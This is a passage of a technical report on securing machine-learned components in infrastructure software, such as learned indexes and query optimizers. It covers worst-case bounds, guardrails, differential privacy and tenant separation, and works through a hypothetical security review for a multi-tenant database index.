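A team could run the same attack three times, giving the attacker full knowledge, a sample of the keys, or neither. If the damage is similar in all three cases, keeping the data secret provides little protection. The comparison also needs a control run with ordinary keys. The team should keep measuring after the attacker stops, because a component may recover at the next retraining or may keep the harmful data for weeks.

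### Testing again after retraining

A test result applies only to the model that the team tested. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until their average rewards were similar, but the conditions that led to mistakes still differed from copy to copy. Some mistakes depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, others on the absolute values. Similar average performance is therefore no evidence that a new model has the same worst case as the old one.

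Repeating every test may take too long. A proof that needs 4.5 hours cannot keep up with a model that retrains every hour, and training 100 copies for each target query is impractical after every update. A team can instead test the training procedure by producing many models and checking each one. If 50 models all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of models from the same procedure would fail, since

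0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This calculation assumes that future training data resembles the data in the test. An attacker who poisons the data breaks that assumption, so some of the 50 training sets should contain poisoned data. Quick checks, such as replaying known attacks, can still run on each new model.

### What a passed test establishes

A search that finds a bad input shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a search that finds nothing puts no limit on the worst case. Several tools have analysed the demand pinning rule, and their results show how far a search can fall short. LENS found the same gap as MetaOpt, which was 7.3 times the largest gap that three standard methods (random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing) found in the same time budget, so a team relying on those methods would have seen only about 14% of it.

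When a search finds no attack, the report should state the tool, the quantity it maximized, the limits on the inputs and the computing time. The team can check the search by running it on a component with a known flaw. If a fuzzer cannot find the memory attack on the original ALEX, its finding nothing on a patched version gives little reassurance.

Leakage tests have a similar limit. A test that finds no timing difference may have used too few measurements to detect a small one. To find the smallest leak the test could have detected, the team can add an artificial delay to one group of copies and reduce it until the test no longer detects it. An attacker may be able to take more measurements than the testers did. If the timing noise is independent between measurements, taking a thousand times as many reveals a difference about 32 times smaller.

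A formal proof gives a bound under the conditions the team wrote down. An exhaustive search can also give one, and mathematics sometimes makes that search feasible by reducing the number of cases. For a single line with a maximum-error target, Sato and colleagues prove that some worst attack places every malicious key next to a legitimate one or in an unbroken run that starts next to one. With seven legitimate keys between 1 and 39 and two malicious keys, this leaves at most 78 combinations to check instead of 496.

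For larger cases, the damage can be bounded by letting the attacker insert the same key more than once, which the paper's setting forbids. At least one of the worst attacks on a single line then repeats one legitimate key, which makes it much easier to find. The real attacker has fewer options and so cannot do more damage than that. For the complete PGM-index, separate upper bounds gave the limit mentioned earlier, 1.92 times the number of segments that the paper's own attack produced. Each bound applies to one set of keys and one number of insertions, so an operator whose data changes has to calculate it again.

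## Which design choices reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A test or proof about one trained model loses much of its value when the model is retrained. Designers can avoid this by enforcing limits in the code around the model, so that the limits hold whatever the model predicts. They can also monitor the component while it runs, keep tenants' data apart, or replace the model with readable code. Most of these defences reduce the speed or memory savings that made the component attractive.

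### Worst-case bounds that hold for any prediction

Learning-augmented algorithms use a prediction but limit the damage it can do. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures that compare an algorithm's performance with the best possible performance if the future were known. Consistency is the worst ratio between the two when the prediction is perfect. Robustness is the worst ratio for any prediction, including one an attacker has influenced.

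The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. Deciding whether to build a temporary index in a database is similar. Running a slow query without the index is like renting for a day, and building the index is like buying the skis.

Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. With b = 10, the skier pays at most 9 + 10 = 19 when 10 would have been enough, and for any b the skier never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. The obvious way to use a forecast is to buy on the first day if it predicts at least b days of skiing, and otherwise to keep renting. If the forecast is right, the skier pays the lowest possible cost. But if it predicts 5 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 10, and this ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

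Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, prove that a small change fixes this. The skier picks a number L between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day L × b, and otherwise at the start of day b/L (both rounded up). The cost ratio is then at most

1 + L with a perfect forecast, and 1 + 1/L with any forecast.

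With L = 0.5, the limits are 1.5 and 3. For b = 10, the rule gives these results:

| Forecast | Buys at the start of | Actual season | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 5 | 30 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | Day 5 | 5 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 8 days | Day 20 | 8 days | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 days | Day 20 | 20 days | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

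A smaller L means relying more on the forecast. With L = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. With L = 1, both limits are 2, the same as ignoring the forecast.

The choice of L is therefore partly a security decision. With L = 0.5, an attacker who controls every forecast can push the ratio towards 3, which is worse than having no model. If every decision has the same lowest possible cost and a share q of the forecasts is wrong, the guaranteed average is

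1.5 × (1 − q) + 3 × q,

which stays below 2 only while q is less than a third. A provider with hostile tenants might reasonably choose an L close to 1.

The rule also makes an attack take more work. Under the obvious rule, a poisoned forecast makes the database build a useless index before anyone has sent a slow query. With L = 0.5 and b = 10, someone must send four slow queries first.

Other problems have harsher trade-offs. For a scheduler that predicts how long jobs will run, Kumar and colleagues give a method that stays within 1.25 times the best total completion time when predictions are perfect, but only within 10 times when they are bad. Giving every job an equal turn needs no predictions and always stays within 2 times the best total. Their paper also corrects a slightly overstated bound for a randomized ski-rental rule in the 2018 conference version, so published proofs are still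 worth checking.

Zhao and colleagues caution that such bounds usually leave out the overhead of making predictions and retraining the model, as well as the effects on other components. An attack that forces constant retraining can therefore do damage without violating the bound.

### Why a bound does not stop a leak

The ski-rental rule can keep its bound and still leak the forecast, which came from other tenants' queries. A tenant can keep sending slow queries on one column and count them until the answers speed up. With L = 0.5 and b = 10, the database builds the index after 4 queries if the forecast was high and after 19 if it was low, so the tenant can tell which it was. Setting L to 1 closes the leak, because the database then always builds the index after 9 queries, but it also makes the forecast useless.

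The PGM-index also leaks despite its bounds, and a tighter error limit (a smaller ε) helps only partly. Schuster and colleagues timed an attacker's lookups with two different sets of other users' keys, rebuilding the index between lookups to remove caching effects. The lookups took about 13% longer with one set than with the other when ε was 8 or 16, and about 24% longer when ε was 128. A B-tree showed almost no difference. A smaller ε also requires more segments, which take up more memory.

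### Guardrails and fallbacks

Many learned components have no proven bound and need guardrails, or runtime checks, instead.

In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) designed checks for machine-learned models that help manage servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They counted 77 management programs on these servers and judged that about 35% could benefit from a model that learns on the server itself. Engineers cannot fully vet such a model before deployment, because it learns from customers' workloads afterwards. SOL therefore requires developers to write checks for four problems: bad input data, an inaccurate model, delays that make a prediction stale, and harm to customers or the server. Operators can also stop a misbehaving program and clean up after it without knowing how it works.

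One test program learned when to run a processor above its normal speed. Under one failure condition, power use rose by 268% without the safeguards and by 18% with them. The tests covered failures that occur in production, but not an attacker who knew the safeguards.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that SOL ties its checks too closely to individual programs and leaves developers too much work. It proposes a small language in which a kernel developer states a property and the action to take when the system violates it. A compiler would turn each statement into a monitor inside the kernel. The first two columns below summarize the paper's six properties, and the third suggests what an attacker could exploit.

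| Property | Example of a check | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | Compare the range and quartiles of the inputs | Harmful inputs within the normal range |
| Similar inputs give similar decisions | Test whether measurement noise changes a network's sending rate | Large changes that the attacker really causes |
| Outputs are legal | Confirm that allocated memory is available | Legal but wasteful decisions |
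| Decisions are good enough | Compare a cache's hit rate with random eviction | Harm to one tenant that the average hides |
| The model saves more than it costs | Compare prediction time with the time gained | Costs elsewhere, such as retraining |
| The system stays fair and keeps making progress | Limit how long a ready task waits | Delays just below the limit |

None of the six concerns what one tenant can learn about another. The framework offers four actions, which an attacker might also turn to advantage:

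| Action | Effect | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Records the violation for engineers | Flooding the log |
| Replace | Switches to a known-safe fallback | Depriving every tenant of the model's benefit |
| Retrain | Fits the model to newer data | Wasting computing time and adding harmful data |
| Deprioritize | Slows or ends some tasks to free resources | Getting another tenant's task slowed or ended |

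Saxena and colleagues tested a guardrail on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a request to a flash drive will be slow. The operating system withdraws requests that the model predicts will be slow and sends them to another copy of the data. The harmful mistake is a "false submit", a slow request that the model predicted would be fast. The guardrail checks the false-submit rate once a second and switches the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. Average delays fell after it switched the model off. In their talk slides, they call the results preliminary, and the test did not involve an attacker.

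### Triggering a guardrail on purpose

Saxena and colleagues recognize that malicious programs could trigger frequent retraining and say that the system must protect against this, but they do not specify how. A team could limit how often the model retrains, cap each tenant's share of the new data, and test the new model before using it. All three would also slow the component's response to genuine changes.

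Fallback gives attackers a similar opportunity. A tenant who shares a drive with others could send bursts of work, slowing requests that the model predicted would be fast. If this pushes the false-submit rate above 5%, the model switches off for everyone. Saxena and colleagues describe the shutdown as temporary, but their example has no rule for switching the model back on, so one second of bad predictions could leave it off until somebody intervenes. A rule that restores the model quickly would let an attacker switch it off repeatedly. Saxena and colleagues also warn that two guardrails can trigger each other and make the system oscillate, even without an attacker.

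An attacker who forces a system to fall back from its model to the conventional algorithm does little harm if that algorithm can handle the full load. Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests a second with its model and 800 without it. If the provider sells all 1,000, an attacker who triggers the fallback overloads the server. If the provider sells only 800, it avoids the overload but gives up the capacity the model was supposed to add.

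Attackers can exploit a protective mechanism itself. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* reports an attack on ALEX's internal nodes that uses a mechanism meant to limit catastrophic costs.

Measurements from another field give a rough idea of how much accuracy a fallback can lose. In *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) describe fraud detection at their employer, the payments company Trustly. Each fallback model omits one group of data, so it still works when the source of that data fails. These models scored up to about 9% lower than the main model on a standard accuracy measure. A last-resort model built into the application scored 58% lower, but handled less than 0.00001% of the volume. That share reflects ordinary failures, and an attacker who could cause the failures could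 control how often the weak model runs.

The design applies to infrastructure software better than the percentages do. A fallback should not depend on the data that an attacker is distorting.

### Separate models for separate tenants

Giving each tenant its own model removes the path through which one tenant's data influences another's service, and so addresses both poisoning and leakage.

The main drawback of giving each tenant a separate model is that each model has less data to learn from. If a tenant sends 10 queries a day, an optimizer that retrains on every 100 queries needs ten days to collect its first training set. A model shared by a thousand such tenants would collect 100 sets of that size a day. The provider also has to store, train and monitor a thousand models instead of one. Schuster and colleagues don't quantify either drawback.

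The boundaries between models must also separate the people who need protection from one another. If a cloud provider gives each hospital its own copy of Bao, hospitals can no longer learn about one another through the model. But an employee could still find out what a colleague searched for, because both use the same copy. Preventing that would require a separate model for each employee or access level, and each model would have even less data to learn from.

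Separate models still run on shared hardware. An attacker who makes their own index grow without limit can exhaust the machine's memory for everyone unless each tenant also has a memory quota.

### Differential privacy

A team that needs a shared model can add randomness to its training, so that no single record changes the result much. Differential privacy makes this precise. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one query, and any set S of possible models,

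Pr[the model trained on D is in S] ≤ e^p × Pr[the model trained on D′ is in S].

A smaller privacy parameter p gives stronger protection. The same protection applies to anything that depends on the training data only through the model, including the plan an optimizer chooses.

In the attack on Bao, this limits how much the attacker can learn from a test. With p = 0.1, a positive result is at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as likely if the colleague ran the query as if they did not. An attacker who was 50% sure that the colleague ran it would be at most 52.5% sure after a positive result. A test with a likelihood ratio of 9 would make the attacker 90% sure.

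Repeated retraining weakens the guarantee because the parameters add up. If the query stays in the training data for 24 retrainings, each with p = 0.1, the limit on the ratio is e^2.4 ≈ 11, which would allow a test as strong as the one with a ratio of 9.

The noise also makes the model less accurate, especially when there is little data. Suppose a component learns the average run time of 100 queries and counts any time above 60 seconds as 60. Changing one query can move the average by up to 60/100 = 0.6 seconds. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of 0.6/p, which is 6 seconds for p = 0.1. With 10,000 queries, the noise falls to 0.06 seconds. Training a neural network is more complicated, but Bao's set of 100 queries would probably be too small for strong protection without losing too much accuracy.

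Differential privacy would also do little against the timing attack on the PGM-index, because it hides individual records, while the attack reveals the overall pattern of many keys. An index has to find exact keys, so even if its model is noisy, it still corrects the prediction by searching the real data, and the time this search takes can leak information.

Schuster and colleagues expect differential privacy to have substantial trade-offs. In the 2022 version of their study, they knew of no work on learned systems that had considered such defences, and they call the effect on performance an open question.

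### Constant-time responses

A timing attack fails if every response takes the same time. Suppose a query takes two seconds with a good plan and eight with a bad one. The database can hold back the fast result until eight seconds have passed, so the user cannot tell which plan it chose.

Delaying finished results takes away the faster response that the model was there to provide, as Schuster and colleagues point out. The processor can still do other work while a result waits, and an index that saves memory still saves it. This defence is therefore better suited to a component adopted to save memory than to one adopted to reduce delays.

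To keep response times constant, the database also needs a limit that no query exceeds. If an attacker can make the query take nine seconds, the extra second is visible again. Many learned components lack the worst-case bounds needed to guarantee such a limit.

Adding small random delays slows responses less than rounding response times up to a few fixed values, but it also hides less. Small random delays would not have stopped the attack on Bao. Schuster and colleagues assumed that the attacker could measure time only to within a second, which was enough because the slowest queries differed by several seconds. An attacker can also average out the delays by repeating a measurement.

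### Tracking information flows

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data and passes the label on to everything computed from it. In the hospital's database, the colleague's query and its recorded run time would both carry the colleague's label. After retraining, the model and every plan it chose would carry the labels of everyone whose queries it had learned from.

A system that strictly enforced labels would refuse to use the model for anyone not allowed to see all the queries it was trained on. This would stop the leak but make the shared model nearly useless. To keep the model useful, engineers would have to decide when the system may remove a label, for instance after training with differential privacy. Schuster and colleagues describe the combination of labels and differential privacy as entirely unstudied, and ask how a given amount of noise should affect a label.

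Tracking may be more practical as an aid to review. On a test system, it could list whose data reaches which model, including paths the team left out of its threat model. It could still miss the last step of a timing attack unless it also tracks waiting times. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that such tools burden developers, but report no measurements of that burden for learned systems. They suggest labelling whole processing steps to reduce the work, and want designers to report added information flows alongside worst-case bounds.

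### Policies written as readable code

Engineers can also use a machine-learning model to write the rule, then leave the model out of the running system. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents PolicySmith, a prototype in which a language model writes ordinary program code for a decision such as which item a cache discards. The engineer supplies a template, a program that checks whether the code is valid, and another that scores its performance.

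PolicySmith searched for a caching rule by generating 25 candidates in each of 20 rounds, testing them on a recording of real requests, and showing the language model the two best so far. One search took 5.5 hours of processor time, and eight searches cost about $7 in fees. The rule found using one recording beat all the conventional rules in the comparison on 48% of the recordings in the same collection, but one conventional rule had a better average.

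The case for this approach is that it brings back code review, since the published caching rule is only about twenty lines long. It gives each object a score, and the cache discards the object with the lowest. These are some of its terms:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Each request for the object | +20 |
| Every 300 units of time since the last request | −1 |
| Larger than three quarters of the cached objects | −25, otherwise +10 |
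| Requested more often than 70% of the cached objects | +50, otherwise −5 |

The rule may have two weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, though neither has been tested. The points for requests have no upper limit, so someone who requests an object 1,000 times gives it 20,000 points, compared with 200 for an object with ten requests. The cache recalculates a score only when someone requests or inserts the object, so the object would keep those points after the attacker stopped. An attacker could fill a shared cache with such objects and displace other users' objects. The hand-written rule of keeping the most frequently requested objects, one of the two examples PolicySmith started from, has the same flaw.

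Because the code compares cached objects with one another, a tenant could insert objects of different sizes, see which ones the cache keeps, and estimate how large other tenants' objects are. Reviewers can see this leak in the code, but the code does not prevent it.

A reviewer also has to know to look for such paths, and the constants in the code are hard to interpret. For example, nobody can explain why the rule divides the age by 300, because the search kept that number for its performance on one recording. Poisoning also remains possible, because an attacker whose requests are in the recording can influence which rule the search selects.

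Automatic checks catch only some errors. In a second experiment, PolicySmith generated 100 rules for controlling network traffic in the Linux kernel. The verifier for eBPF, the modern form of BPF, accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the language model received the error messages. On a test link, the accepted rules used between 23% and 98% of the available capacity. The verifier had confirmed that they were safe to run in the kernel, but it does not measure how well they work. Zhao and colleagues likewise stress that a language model's output has no guarantee of consistency or robustness without a new proof.

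Dwivedula and colleagues suggest combining generation with fuzzing, formal methods or worst-case tests. They also propose that monitors such as guardrails could start a new search when conditions change. An attacker might then trigger new searches, as they might trigger retraining. Each search would produce code that somebody has to review, and the $7 cost does not include the reviewers' time.

### Defences compared by attack

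The entries below assume that the team has implemented each defence correctly.

| Defence | Adversarial inputs | Data poisoning | Timing attacks | Tampering | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Do not stop them | Limit the damage | Less benefit from good predictions |
| Guardrails with a fallback | Limit the damage if they react in time | Limit the damage if they react in time | Do not stop them; the switch may itself leak | Limit the damage if they react in time | Monitoring and spare capacity |
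| Separate models | Confine bad predictions to the attacker's model | Stop it between tenants | Stop leaks through the model | Do not stop it | Less data for each model; more models to run |
| Differential privacy | Little effect | Limits the influence of a few records | Protects single records but not overall patterns | Little effect | Accuracy; not measured for learned systems |
| Constant-time responses | No effect | No effect | Stop them if no response exceeds the limit | No effect | Faster responses |
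| Information-flow tracking | Little effect | Shows who can influence the model | Shows most of the path but may miss the delay | Little effect | Developers' time; not measured |
| Generated, readable code | Makes bad cases easier to find | Attackers can still influence the search | Makes some leaks easier to see | Attackers can still distort the search's measurements | Review of every new version |

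## What would a security review process cover?

Every defence has drawbacks and leaves some attacks open, so a review process sets out who decides which defences a component needs, when they decide, and on what evidence. The process below, which no company or standards body has adopted, takes its timing and approval steps from launch reviews that operators have published and its security questions from research on learned systems.

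The same hypothetical example illustrates every stage of the review. A provider sells a managed database. Four customers share each server, which has 16 GB of memory, and a single B-tree indexes all their records. The database team wants to replace the B-tree with an updatable learned index, such as ALEX, to speed up lookups and save memory.

### What published launch reviews offer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, turns lessons from past incidents into review questions that teams answer about their own services, as its *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022) describes. According to AWS's *Gaining adoption*, a review starts when a team proposes a new service, a new feature or an architecture change. The team answers design questions first, then testing questions, and finishes with a plan for the remaining risks. AWS has separate checklists for major and minor features,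 and expects teams to review their full service at least once a year.

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many machines, has a similar review for new features. *KEP-1194* (2019), the proposal that introduced the review, pointed out that a feature's developers normally set their own release criteria, so the people who operate the software were not always represented. The project tried the review on several releases before making approval compulsory. It found in these trials that reviewers from outside the group that built a feature noticed things the group had missed.

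*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adapts NASA's staged review of new technology to machine learning. At the end of each stage, reviewers either let the project advance or return a list of tasks, preferably quantified. They can also send the project back to an earlier stage.

The first review can be advisory. *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (2013) describes an operator whose developers present a system's expected performance, capacity needs and dependencies while they are still analysing the problem. The support team notes any issues, and a final review before launch checks whether the developers have dealt with them. An early review suits learned components because the team can still change who shares the model.

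All these reviews concentrate on reliability. KEP-1194 explicitly leaves out guidance for particular kinds of deployment, such as single-tenant or multi-tenant, although that distinction matters most for a learned component. AWS's *The ORR tool* comes closer by suggesting a group of questions called "Defense against customers", but its example is overload, not one customer learning about another.

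### When a review starts, and which form to use

The size of the review depends on who shares the component and whether it learns from live requests.

| | Trained offline | Learns in service |
|---|---|---|
| One user | Short form | Short form, plus tests of retraining and rollback |
| Several tenants | Full form, repeated in part for each new model | Full form, with limits that hold between reviews |

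On the one-page short form, the team states what the component decides, whose activity shapes its training data, the most time and memory it can use, and how to switch it off. Someone outside the team reads the answers. A memory allocator trained on recordings of one internal program would normally need only the short form. If the answers show that strangers can influence the program, as visitors to a website can, the team moves to the full form.

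The learned index in the case serves four customers and changes with every batch of insertions, so it needs the full form. After approval, these changes would reopen the review:

| Change | Reason | Example from the case |
|---|---|---|
| New source of training data | More people can poison the model or leak through it | The index starts to learn from lookups as well as stored keys |
| New model input | It may carry private information or be easier to manipulate | The model also receives the time of day |
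| New tenant boundary | Different people now share what the model has learned | The provider merges small customers' indexes to save memory |
| Move to online learning | Nobody can inspect a model between training and use | A nightly rebuild becomes a continuous one |
| New kind of request | It may make a known attack possible | Customers may store duplicate keys |
| Weaker limit or different fallback | Earlier tests relied on the old one | The provider moves the database to smaller servers |

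Routine retraining does not reopen the review if the procedure, data sources and limits stay the same. The yearly review covers gradual changes, such as a customer's data growing a hundredfold without any single change that would trigger a review.

### Who takes part

*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) recommends balancing infrastructure engineers and applied AI engineers when a model goes into an existing production system, because hidden assumptions in the model can cause failures then. The SecMLOps framework of Zhang and colleagues defines eight roles, more than most index teams could fill.

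Four people could provide the necessary knowledge in the database case. The engineer who owns the index explains how it works, and a colleague who understands the fitting procedure explains what changes when the index is retrained. A security engineer from another team looks for attacks. An operator who answers alarms at night says what they would notice and what they could switch off. The head of the database service reads their findings and accepts or rejects the remaining risks, so that the people who want to launch the index don't make that decision.

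The outsider needs permission to disagree. AWS's *Iteration* describes experienced engineers called "Ops Champions", who challenge a team's answers to the checklist. However, a central security group could not do all this work alone. In a Kubernetes interview (2023), an engineer involved in the project's reviews says a central team cannot enforce production readiness, so everyone who designs a feature has to think about it from the start.

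### The early review: threat model, flows and bounds

The database team fills in the threat-model template before it writes any code. These are its main entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Where to look for a record; the alternative is the existing B-tree |
| People affected | Four customers who may compete with one another, and each customer's staff |
| Protected assets | Records, the spacing of each customer's keys, lookup times and server memory |
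| Training data | All stored keys, to which any customer can add |
| Learning schedule | Continuous; the index refits parts of itself as they fill |
| Correctness | A wrong prediction delays an answer but does not change it |
| Attackers | A customer who inserts crafted keys; a customer who times lookups; another process on the server |
| Attacker's resources | An ordinary account, the published source code and a rough idea of the range of keys |
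| Harm | A crash or slowdown for all four customers; a competitor learns when another is busy |
| Same harm without the model? | A customer could overload the B-tree, but its memory grows only in proportion to the records |
| Exclusions | Dishonest administrators and stolen passwords, which existing controls cover |

The team also writes down what the learned index adds and what it gives up, as Schuster and colleagues recommend for all learned systems. Here n is the number of keys, D is the depth of the learned index's tree, and m is the maximum node size.

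| | B-tree | Learned index |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup time | O(log n) | O(D + log m) |
| Insertion time | O(log n) | May shift every key in a node, or start a series of splits |
| Memory | Proportional to n | Can grow exponentially with hostile insertions |
| What affects a customer's lookups | Mainly the number of keys | The number and spacing of everyone's keys |

The last row describes the most serious problem in the design. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated the timing leak on the PGM-index and not on ALEX, but ALEX's structure also depends on how all the keys are spaced. Limits on memory and speed would not stop such a leak, so the reviewers advise the team to build a separate index for each customer, and the team agrees.

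The reviewers also consider using the PGM-index because of its worst-case bounds. That would exchange one set of attacks for another. Sato and colleagues found that their poisoning attack on the PGM-index consistently degraded performance more than the attacks designed for ALEX.

### What a quota can and cannot do

Separate indexes still share the server's memory, so one customer's index could crash the server for all four. The obvious defence is a quota on insertions. When Schuster and colleagues attacked ALEX on a machine with 16 GB of memory, it crashed within 14 seconds, after 14 million hostile insertions. That is a million insertions a second. If the provider allows each customer 10,000 a second, the same attack takes

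14,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,400 seconds,

or about 23 minutes. Two accounts working together would need about 12 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the damage depends on the number of insertions, not their speed. ALEX's design partly supports this assumption, because several of its rules depend on operation counts. For example, it checks after every 64 insertions whether a node has had to shift too many keys. But Schuster and colleagues did not measure a slowed attack. If the index released unused memory between insertions, the attack would take longer.

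The 14 million figure is also only one measurement. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* reports results for the same attack on other machines and data sets, and for a more efficient attack that inserts one key repeatedly. The last column below applies the quota to each result.

| Attack | Server memory | Insertions before the crash | Time to send them at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
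| Neighbouring keys, original test | 16 GB | 14 million | 23 minutes |
| Neighbouring keys, map longitudes | 64 GB | 63 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Neighbouring keys, YCSB user IDs | 64 GB | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| Neighbouring keys, lognormal data | 64 GB | No crash after 200 million | More than 5 hours |
| One repeated key, four data sets | 64 to 384 GB | 423 to 692 | Less than 0.1 seconds |

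Repeating a key works so well because ALEX splits a crowded node by halving its key range, and identical keys always end up in the same half. If a node for keys from 10 to 20 contains 200 copies of key 13, one more copy can make the node slow enough that ALEX splits it. All the copies then go into the node for 10 to 15, then into the node for 12.5 to 15, and the splits continue.

A single insertion sets off this whole series. In a test on a server with 256 GB, memory then filled at 0.84 GB a second, a rate that would use it all in about five minutes. At the same rate, 16 GB would fill in 19 seconds. A quota controls how many requests enter the index, but it can't stop a request already running. To spread the 423 insertions over 23 minutes, the provider would have to allow only one every three seconds.

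The index therefore needs a memory cap that it checks before every allocation, including those in the middle of an insertion. When an index reaches its cap, it refuses the allocation and the database starts building a B-tree from that customer's records. Lookups continue during the rebuild, but the customer's insertions must wait. The quota is still useful because it slows attacks that need millions of keys and gives operators time to respond.

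### Finding memory for the fallback

The server must have enough free memory to build a B-tree even when an attacker has just used up the learned index's share. Suppose each customer's B-tree would need 2 GB, and a learned index normally needs 0.5 GB but the team caps it at 1 GB. Operators rebuild one index at a time and delete the learned one afterwards.

| Plan | Memory set aside for indexes |
|---|---|
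| Four B-trees | 8 GB |
| Four learned indexes, no cap or fallback | 2 GB |
| Four capped indexes, room for one fallback | 4 × 1 + 2 = 6 GB |
| Four capped indexes, room for all to fall back in turn | 9 GB |

The last plan needs 9 GB, more than the original design, because during the fourth rebuild the server holds three finished B-trees, one capped learned index and the B-tree under construction. The 6 GB plan would save the provider 2 GB, but if two customers triggered fallbacks on the same day, the second could not insert records until the provider moved it to another server.

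The reviewers choose 9 GB because a newly reported attack may force the provider to switch off every learned index at once, which the 6 GB plan would not allow without spare servers. This choice eliminates the memory saving, so only faster lookups can now justify the project. The figures would change with different sizes, but any server that can return all its customers to B-trees must have enough memory for all those B-trees.

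### Choosing the tests

Published results help the team decide what to test first. Jue found that only insertions into a running ALEX slowed lookups noticeably, so testing for poisoning before the build is a low priority. The first test can use random keys, since they did about as much damage as chosen ones. Jue didn't run insertions and lookups at the same time, but the team should, because customers do.

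The team should measure speed as well as memory. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* also reports attacks that slow unmodified ALEX. With map longitudes as keys, the attacks reduced throughput by a factor of 2.1 to 8.8 when half the requests were insertions, and by a factor of up to 12 when a tenth were. With two of the other data sets, the researchers could not measure the slowdown because the index ran out of memory first.

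The limits in the last column are examples. The team agrees on the actual limits before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Insert one key 1,000 times | The database rejects the copies; with that check disabled, the memory cap holds |
| Insert runs of neighbouring keys at the full quota | The cap holds, and the slowest 1% of other customers' lookups take at most 10% longer |
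| Insert random keys during lookups, with real keys as a control | Lookups take at most 1.5 times as long as in the control run |
| Time one customer's lookups while another's keys are regular, then irregular | No larger difference than with B-trees |
| Send a surge of requests from one customer | Other customers stay within their promised response times |
| Switch to B-trees during an attack | No records lost, and no server runs out of memory |

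The surge test comes from AWS's *Appendix B*, a list of sample review questions. The timing test needs the B-tree as a comparison because processor caches can also cause small timing differences. Schuster and colleagues measured lookup times of 112 nanoseconds for one set of keys in a B-tree and 99 for another. When they rebuilt the tree between lookups, both sets took about 185 nanoseconds.

The team should test with keys from real customers, with their permission, or with artificial keys that have similar spacing, because a test on one convenient data set could miss the worst case.

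### Release conditions and decision

Before release, the new index runs in shadow mode, receiving copies of real requests while the B-tree still supplies the answers. The team should add hostile requests to these copies. Shadow mode uses extra memory. A canary release then gives the index to a few customers before the rest. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* lists shadow mode and canary releases among the tests for the last stage of development.

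*Introduction of Prod Readiness Review in KEPs* (Belamaric, 2020) gives five conditions for new Kubernetes features. Operators must be able to monitor a feature, turn it off without major consequences while it is still new, and return to the previous version without losing data. The feature must also scale and have enough documentation. A learned index can meet the rollback condition because it holds the same records as the B-tree, but only if the team has rehearsed switching back on a server that is short of memory.

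In the case, the reviewers reject the original proposal for one shared learned index. If the tests succeed, they approve a separate learned index for each customer who asks for one, on these conditions:

- The learned index handles only keys that cannot repeat. Indexes on columns such as surnames remain B-trees. Adding a record number to each copy would make the keys unique, but it would also pack them tightly together, which is the pattern that the other attack uses.
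- The memory cap applies during insertions, and the server keeps 9 GB for indexes.
- Each customer may insert at most 10,000 records a second.
- An index that falls back stays a B-tree until an engineer has looked at the cause, so an attacker cannot switch it back and forth.
- The approval expires after a year.

Some risks remain, and the head of the service has to accept them by name:

| Remaining risk | Reason for accepting it |
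|---|---|
| Staff of the same customer share an index and may learn about one another from its speed | The provider warns customers and offers a B-tree instead |
| A customer can slow down its own index or force it to fall back | The damage falls mainly on that customer, though the rebuild uses shared processor time |
| Customers can still affect one another through shared processors and caches | The B-tree has the same weakness |
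| An attacker may stay just below every limit | The permitted slowdown is small |
| A new attack may evade all the tests | The provider can return every customer to a B-tree |

A hospital whose employees must not learn about one another's searches should probably reject the learned index. For a retailer whose staff may all see the same orders, the first risk hardly matters.

A team may want to launch before it has met every condition. If a feature's review is incomplete, Kubernetes removes the feature from the planned release unless its developers obtain an exception. The database provider could allow exceptions too, but it should record who granted each one and when it ends.

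### Monitoring after release

For each customer's index, operators should record memory use, the number of splits and refits per thousand insertions, and the time taken by typical and unusually slow lookups. A rise in splits without a similar rise in records would be an early sign of an attack, although a customer who imports unusual data could cause it too.

An alarm alone is too slow to stop a series of splits. One of AWS's sample questions is whether automatic tests detect certain failures in under five minutes, which is a reasonable limit for many services. But an index growing at 0.84 GB a second would take up another 252 GB in that time. Even a check every second would be too slow in this case, because the index normally has only 0.5 GB left below its cap.

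Saxena and colleagues propose a guardrail language with two kinds of trigger, one that runs at fixed intervals and one tied to a function in the code. The memory cap needs a trigger tied to the function that allocates memory. Timed checks are enough for gradual changes such as slower lookups.

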